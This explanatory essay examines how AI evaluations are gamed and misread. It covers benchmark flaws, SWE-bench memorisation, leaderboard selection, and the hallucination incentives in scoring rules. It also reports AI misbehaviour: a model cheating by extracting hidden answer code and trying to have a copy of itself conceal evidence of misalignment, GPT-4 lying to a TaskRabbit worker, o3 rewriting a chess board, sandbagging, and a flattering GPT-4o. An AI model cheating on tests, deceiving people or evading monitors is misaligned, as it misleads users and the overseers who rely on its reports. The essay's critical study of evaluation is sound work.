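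A commercial motive is also plausible, because ChatGPT competes for users and a more agreeable assistant might keep more of them. Lambert reports that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the backlash. He disagrees, concluding from conversations with people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories that they don't think about keeping users engaged. He also notes that heavier use raises OpenAI's costs. But the people who train a model may not decide whether to launch it. Executives could care about growth even if the trainers don't, and a reward based on users' approval could serve that aim without anyone asking for flattery.

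The quick reversal could have followed either an honest mistake or a deliberate attempt to increase engagement, because a company would want to undo the second too if it found that the damage to its reputation outweighed the benefit.

OpenAI wrote this account itself, and it would be less embarrassing to admit misreading some evidence than to admit putting growth first. The account omits the A/B test figures, the number of testers who were uneasy, the weight given to the new reward and who made the decision. The company's records of earlier updates would be particularly useful. OpenAI had good reason to discount the testers' impressions if they had often felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, but overruling them is much harder to defend if their unease had usually preceded real problems. Records of other launches could also help identify commercial pressure, for instance if managers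 demanded more evidence from testers who opposed a popular update than from those who opposed an unpopular one.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence would be easy to keep if a formal test had also found the problem, but much harder if users liked the new model, its scores were good, and experienced testers still felt that something was wrong.

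## Benchmarks as development goals

OpenAI did not publish most of the numbers behind its GPT-4o launch. But developers do publish scores on benchmarks that their competitors also use, and these public tests can end up determining what a whole field works on.

Suppose the team with the helpful assistant announces that it solves 70% of the problems in a well-known coding test, and a rival then announces 74%. Customers and journalists can now compare the two numbers, so the first team wants a higher one. If it has eight candidate versions of its next model, it can raise its score by releasing the one that does best, even without training on the test. How readable the code is doesn't affect the score, so it plays no part in the choice, and after a few rounds the team may stop checking it.

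### From narrow tasks to general abilities

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is the classic statement of the problem. Its title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world and finds a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall.

Early benchmarks were more modest than later ones and tested practical tasks, such as recognising speech or translating text. In the 1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted a method in which competitors received the same data for the same task and a referee scored their results. Researchers who used to update their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

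Raji and colleagues object to the later treatment of some benchmarks as measures of general ability. They focus on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet's makers took their categories from an existing dictionary database, and 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience", which are another example of the streetlight effect, but GLUE's name implies that it measures language understanding in general.

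A benchmark's name affects what people conclude from a score. In January 2021, Microsoft described one model's better-than-human result on GLUE's successor as "an important milestone toward general AI". A popular test can also narrow the methods researchers try. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves, which won games, and to neglect other approaches and problems. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks but have each one test a specific task in a known context, and would use other methods to investigate broader abilities.

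### What 445 benchmark papers report

Raji and colleagues argued from a few prominent cases. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common such weaknesses are among language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the three language conferences). They narrowed these to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", then to 522 by using GPT-4o mini to screen for relevance. Finally, 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445.

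One expert answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it set out to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what it claimed. A second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. To check how much the judgements depended on the reader, two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

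| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared scores using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Chose at least some tasks to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used only data that were readily available | 12.3% |

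The first figure is better than critics of benchmarks might expect. But nearly half of the definitions were of concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness, so only about four papers in ten stated a widely accepted definition.

Bean and colleagues recorded how each paper chose its tasks, but not whether it justified the choice. Of these papers, 12.3% relied entirely on available data and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Relying on available data can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators contain numbers that people can work with by hand. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

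The lack of statistical tests matters most when developers use small differences to choose between models. If two models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, their scores on a 500-question test will differ by about two percentage points on average through luck alone (somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same questions). A team that always releases the higher scorer will sometimes be choosing at random, even though the scores appear to justify its choice.

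The review covers what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, so a benchmark may be better than its description in the paper. It also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, which may be the ones developers care about most.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A benchmark's scoring rule can encourage bad behaviour even when every question is sound. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this applies to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

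Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering scores *p* points on average and admitting ignorance scores 0. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even when the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Two models might answer the same 70 questions correctly on a 100-question benchmark that counts only correct answers. On the other 30, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting a fifth of them right. The guessing model scores 76 to the other's 70, despite giving 24 false answers. A developer that picks its models by this score will pick the guessing model, even if no one at the company wants a model that makes things up.

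Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering is now

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

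With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which appears to be a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

| Chance that the answer is correct | Average score for answering, no penalty | Average score for answering, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

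Under this rule, the bold model loses 72 points for its 24 errors and finishes with 4, while the cautious one keeps its 70.

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a separate test for hallucination would not be enough if the main benchmarks stayed the same. They compare hallucination with a model's habit of beginning too many answers with "Certainly", which one extra test can fix because dropping the word does not lower scores on other tests. Admitting uncertainty, however, lowers scores on almost all tests. Of ten popular evaluations that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still score it below a passable answer containing falsehoods. They therefore want to change the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on.

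Kalai and colleagues also show that a model will make errors after its initial training on text, even if the text has no errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their argument about scoring rules is meant to explain why hallucinations persist after later training, which often aims to reduce them, rather than how they originate.

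It is unclear how much benchmark scoring contributes to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that it creates an incentive to guess, but they don't report an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and the resulting models hallucinated less. Companies also have reasons to avoid false answers, such as keeping customers, and these could outweigh a few points on a benchmark. There is also no single correct confidence threshold for answering. Somebody trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess that would be unacceptable from a medical assistant. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but think this matters less if the instructions state them.

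A developer may know that guessing is harmful, but if it trains its model to be cautious and its rivals don't, the model falls behind in the published benchmark tables. Each developer would therefore have an incentive to reward guessing even if they all agreed with the paper.

### Two coding tests and their flaws

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public projects written in Python. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it. It then has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see.

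OpenAI found that many of these problems were unfair, and hired software engineers to check 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers across the industry adopted it as a standard measure for new models. OpenAI also used progress on this kind of problem in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model's abilities are dangerous.

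Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting the score. The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not ask for. For example, one description mentioned a single fault, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other defects.

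The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for a strong model, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that could not pass any of those 82 could score at most about 84%, only about three points above the best published score, which had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible, and its written reasoning on one included information about a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some problems, so those problems were evidently in their training data. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised, so it is hard to say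 how much of the recent progress was real.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 problems in the public part of the test as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken. In the eight months before the audit, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

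If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. Some were probably too easy. The engineers judged that the most common fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark was a test that incomplete repairs could pass. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or memorised the original code. OpenAI had found some cases of memorisation in its earlier audit, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

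OpenAI has an interest in these findings because it sells models that the tests rank, and a company whose scores have stopped rising may prefer to blame the test. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, and it published evidence against its own model, so the audits are not simply self-serving.

Relying on the test at first looks like sound prioritisation, so it would be unfair to call the eighteen months developers spent on it wasted. When models could solve only a minority of the problems, a ceiling of 84% left plenty of room to distinguish better models from worse ones. The flaws became serious once the best models approached that ceiling. It is harder to explain why nobody published such an audit sooner. Having six engineers review each problem is expensive, so this may be partly because each company waited for another to pay for it. A company whose scores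 were still rising had even less reason to check the test.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, has no fixed questions for models to memorise. A visitor types anything they like, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

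*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the result they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month or so before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 between January and March. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

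Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If a company enters equally good versions of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. On the usual scale for such scores, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of the votes. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

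LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If luck alone can separate two copies of one model by four places, a company that can enter many times and choose its result has an advantage over one that enters once.

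LMArena argues more convincingly that private testing raises scores only slightly. It estimates that even 50 private tests add about 11 points to a score when each version has 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive after the release. Singh and colleagues estimated much larger gains from a simulation, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

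New votes can correct for a lucky score, but not for a company's choice of a version that suits the voters. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, and users were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the ranked version may have been one that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and that users could not get. More votes would only have confirmed that people enjoyed talking to that version, as with the flattering GPT-4o.

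LMArena regards selection of this kind as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. The benefit depends on how closely visitors' votes match what other users need, and an experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the match is limited. They trained a model on varying amounts of data from the leaderboard. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard itself, since it uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge. The experiment still shows that training on such data can improve a score much more than it improves the model in general.

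The two sides also disagree about fairness. Most of Singh and colleagues worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than others. They describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. By LMArena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had done no private testing before their study.

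Neither side denies that companies could test many versions and leave most of the scores unpublished. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the organisers' first public reply for not addressing this point. In their longer response, the organisers promise to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the company tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but the scores of the other 26 versions could still go unpublished.

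### Why benchmarks have worked

In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms, including narrow goals, gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but asks why machine learning advanced so quickly anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data locked away. Instead, they put it on the internet, and thousands of teams tuned their models against the same few datasets for years, which in theory should have made the results worthless.

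His answer is that a model's accuracy on one set of pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models stays much the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agree with those on ImageNet, and rankings on ImageNet carry over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as they could manage. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

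This defence is strong because a developer choosing between two methods needs only the ranking. It also helps to sort the flaws described above by whether they affect the ranking. A faulty coding test that rejects correct repairs from every model lowers all the scores but may not change their order. A scoring rule that favours guessing can change the order by moving models that guess more often above those that guess less. A leaderboard that some companies enter more often than others can also change the order.

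According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, benchmarks are the only check on machine learning researchers, who otherwise experiment as they please. Without these common tests, a small laboratory with a better method would have to persuade people by reputation or argument, where large companies have the advantage.

Hardt doubts that benchmarks' past success will continue by itself. ImageNet models all trained on the same pictures, whereas language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. One model may rank higher only because it saw more material like the test, so Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. Many current benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change which of the strong ones comes first. As models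 overtake the people who mark their answers, researchers are also turning to other models as judges, which tend to favour themselves.

His evidence shows that the rankings carried over from one set of labelled pictures to another, but he doesn't stress that they may not carry over to qualities that none of these datasets measured, such as whether a model admits that it is unsure.

### Ideas that score badly at first

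A ranking that is accurate today can still be a poor guide to which ideas deserve more work. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them. They argue that when a whole field judges work by benchmark scores, no part of it keeps working on ideas that score badly.

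Suppose an established method scores 70 and improves by one point a year, while a new one scores 60 and could improve by three. The new method would catch up after five years. If researchers can't publish results below the best existing score, most will have given up long before that. Part of the established method's lead also comes from years of tuning, and from software and hardware that suit it, rather than from the underlying idea.

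Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, are the paper's best example. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival technique, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the time, and many researchers switched to it. Neural networks overtook it once they had more data, better training methods and the fast chips developed for video games. Similarly, researchers were trying neural approaches to machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years afterwards.

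These examples rely on hindsight, like those that defenders of incremental safety research use. Most methods that score 60 never reach 70, and a field that kept funding all of them would have less money for those that work. The ideas in them also all survived. Neural networks had enough supporters to outlast the bad years, and researchers eventually demonstrated their success on benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that in translation, benchmarks delayed the change but eventually confirmed it. Nobody can count the ideas that disappeared for good, which would support their case most strongly.

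Their claim is therefore more convincing as an argument for variety than as an estimate of the loss. They want to keep benchmarking alongside other ways of judging research. As in the five-project illustration, a single test can push every researcher towards the known project even though each is behaving sensibly.

Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is getting more serious as developers try to build systems that are safe, interpretable and aligned. Whether a model is safe depends partly on criteria that people have to work out and agree on, while whether it has labelled a picture of a dog correctly doesn't depend on who is asking. Hardt's evidence that rankings can be trusted comes almost entirely from questions like the labelling one, and researchers have yet to show that rankings can also be trusted on questions like safety.

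## Arguing for one reading of the evidence

People can disagree about what an accurate score means. Suppose the thumbs-up rate for the helpful assistant rises by three points. At the launch meeting, the product manager argues that users find the new version more helpful and shows the charts that support this. The tester who found it ingratiating argues that users enjoy flattery and reads out the worst examples. Each leaves out whatever would help the other side, and the committee chooses between the two arguments.

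Advocacy means arguing to win. In *What You Don't Know About Making Decisions* (2001), the business scholars David Garvin and Michael Roberto contrast it with inquiry, in which a group tests several interpretations against each other. They blame many bad decisions on executives who consider too few options and don't evaluate them enough. *Advocacy vs Inquiry*, a guide for computer security teams, adds that advocacy tends to reward the loudest, most senior or most persistent person.

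An inquiry into the thumbs-up rate would start by asking what each explanation predicts. If the new version is more helpful, more users should finish their tasks. If it is more flattering, it should agree more often with users who are wrong. The product manager and the tester could settle on those two checks before either saw the results.

People can build a one-sided case knowingly, as a defence lawyer does, or without noticing. *Before You Make That Big Decision…* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) describes confirmation bias as leading people to ignore evidence that contradicts what they already believe. Motivated reasoning leads them to accept a conclusion because they want it to be true. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a motive to believe it will succeed. A tester who expects it to fail may show confirmation bias without such a motive, dismissing good results even though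 she would love to be wrong.

### Twenty-nine answers to one question

Honest people can also reach different results because they chose different methods. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

The study compared the teams' answers as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If light-skinned players got 4 red cards per 1,000 appearances (an invented figure), dark-skinned players would get about 3.6 on the lowest estimate, 5.2 on the median and 12 on the highest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

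The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors that an analysis takes into account, such as a player's position. Neither a team's prior beliefs, its expertise nor other analysts' ratings of its work readily explained its result. The study shows that people can read the same evidence differently without bad faith. But these analysts had little to gain from either answer, and people with a product to sell might be less even-handed.

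Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed the variation in results to an unclear question. One team might ask whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, another whether referees treat them differently for the same foul. Once they fixed a precise question, the results varied much less. If they are right, people who disagree about a result should first check that they are answering the same question. Two recent disputes about AI models suggest this is good advice.

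### How to count a cheat

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then awaiting release (METR, 2026). Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

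The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the three cheated attempts are excluded, it succeeds on four out of seven, or 57%, so its horizon is longer than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. When the set contains few long tasks, a few such decisions can change the estimate considerably.

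Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be wrong, since finding hidden source code takes some skill. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get a pass by any means. That number is no use to a customer who wants working software, but it might be useful to somebody worried about what a model could do against its users' wishes.

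The choice also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both, although the tasks in the set take people a day at most.

METR had chosen its standard rule before it tested Sol, so it could not have picked the rule to suit the result. Even so, it considered none of the three figures robust, and nobody in its account argues for the 270-hour figure. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems sensible, but relying on the trend makes it harder to notice a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review the post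 before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR also had to interpret the cheating itself. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It also said that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Both statements are reasonable, but together they imply that the amount of visible misbehaviour is weak evidence of whether a model is safe. METR accepts this, and says that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a better-behaved model from one that is better at evading monitors.

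### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI argued much more openly over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Henry, Wexler and colleagues introduced for the ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Companies care about the results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading laboratories published scores on the ARC-AGI series alongside their models in 2025.

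ARC Prize originally tested every model through the same plain harness, to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who had built software around it. The news site The Decoder describes a test that supports this policy, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from its list of moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3%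 to 38.3%.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. The article's headline is an example, because Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's settings and the public games, whereas Opus 5's 30.2% came from the official harness and games that ARC Prize keeps private.

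OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two kinds of harness. One of them, the Provider Adapter harness, uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
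| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with the maximum. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize said it was not claiming this, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

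Each organisation stood to gain from its reading, but also had a good argument for it. OpenAI's customers use the settings in the adapter, so that score better reflects the product they are buying. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. It isn't perfectly neutral, though, because it disadvantages models trained to keep their reasoning.

Neither argument justifies the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage had made the mistake of comparing them. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

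The Next Web also reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several other scores had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replies that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Most of the changes favoured OpenAI, but a couple raised Anthropic's scores, and there were too few changes overall to tell whether they came from advocacy or haste.

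### Talking apes and scheming models

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, make a more serious accusation of one-sided reading against a whole line of research. They examine studies of whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

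Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to express something new. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he documented every session and studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation was that he had learned to keep signing until somebody gave him what he wanted.

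Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him about being blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so it may have been following instructions. Another study's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheats at chess seems sound, because the model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which could just be bad ones.

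They also propose a control for studies that give a model contradictory instructions, such as to achieve a goal at all costs and to shut itself down. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then give it information showing that another is better. If the model's responses waver in the same way, the alarming scenario adds nothing to the original finding.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning as one cause. Many of these researchers worry about powerful AI and belong to a close community that expects it soon, so they may see scheming too readily. That is plausible, but the paper has no direct evidence. To test the idea, someone could give the same transcripts to researchers with different expectations and compare their classifications. In the football study, prior beliefs did not readily explain the results, although those analysts cared less about the answer.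 The criticisms of method, such as a missing control condition, don't depend on anyone's motives.

A defender of the research could reply that one good example is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it doesn't show how often the model will do it. Summerfield and colleagues draw the same distinction between capability and propensity, and they accept that early findings can be useful. The analogy with chimpanzees is also weaker in one respect, because chimpanzees were no better at language in 1979 than in 1969, whereas AI models change every few months. A poor study of an old model might therefore turn out to describe a new one accurately.

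The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol meets some of their demands. METR was testing the model's ability to write software and had not told it to cheat. OpenAI also used real coding tasks from its employees to estimate how often Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, and compared the rate with earlier models. Transformer reports a rate of about one task in 400. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively, which is the kind of ordinary explanation Terrace looked for. This explanation fits less well with another incident METR mentions, in which the model tried to get a second copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

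### When failure has a simpler explanation

Researchers can also understate what models can do. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a team at Apple used puzzles of adjustable size to compare models that write out long reasoning before answering with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the team took as a sign of fundamental limitations.

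*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers longer than the models could write. Its human author credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Anybody can check whether a puzzle has a solution, so the first objection can be tested even if Claude Opus was biased in favour of models.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for 7 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. It will solve the puzzle in 88% of attempts with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and practically never with 15. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle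 collapses even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, because no test should count a correct refusal as a failure. The objection about length explains less, because it can't account for failures on puzzles whose solutions would have fitted easily. A model that reasoned well might also catch its own slips in a long answer. The *Comment* suggests accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that produces the moves. But the program for this puzzle is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it without being able to follow it.

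The evidence still supports the narrower finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions. Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games even in the plain harness, which makes it harder to believe that the limits were fundamental. In both the Apple study and the scheming studies, researchers treated a striking result as evidence about a model's inner abilities before they had ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as an instruction to misbehave or a limit on length.

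### What a winning interpretation changes

The clearest effect on an evaluation is at ARC Prize. In July, OpenAI argued for two settings, and by September ARC Prize had tested Astra with both. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for two harnesses with separately labelled results. ARC Prize doesn't credit OpenAI's post with the change, but Chollet's response makes the connection likely. ARC Prize is also considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation, though it attributes this to Astra's success, not to the argument about harnesses.

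At METR, the order of events is evidence against such an effect. By January 2026, METR had changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, and had increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) then called for still longer tasks because the best models were close to solving the existing ones. Both decisions came before the trouble with Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned that capabilities were "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

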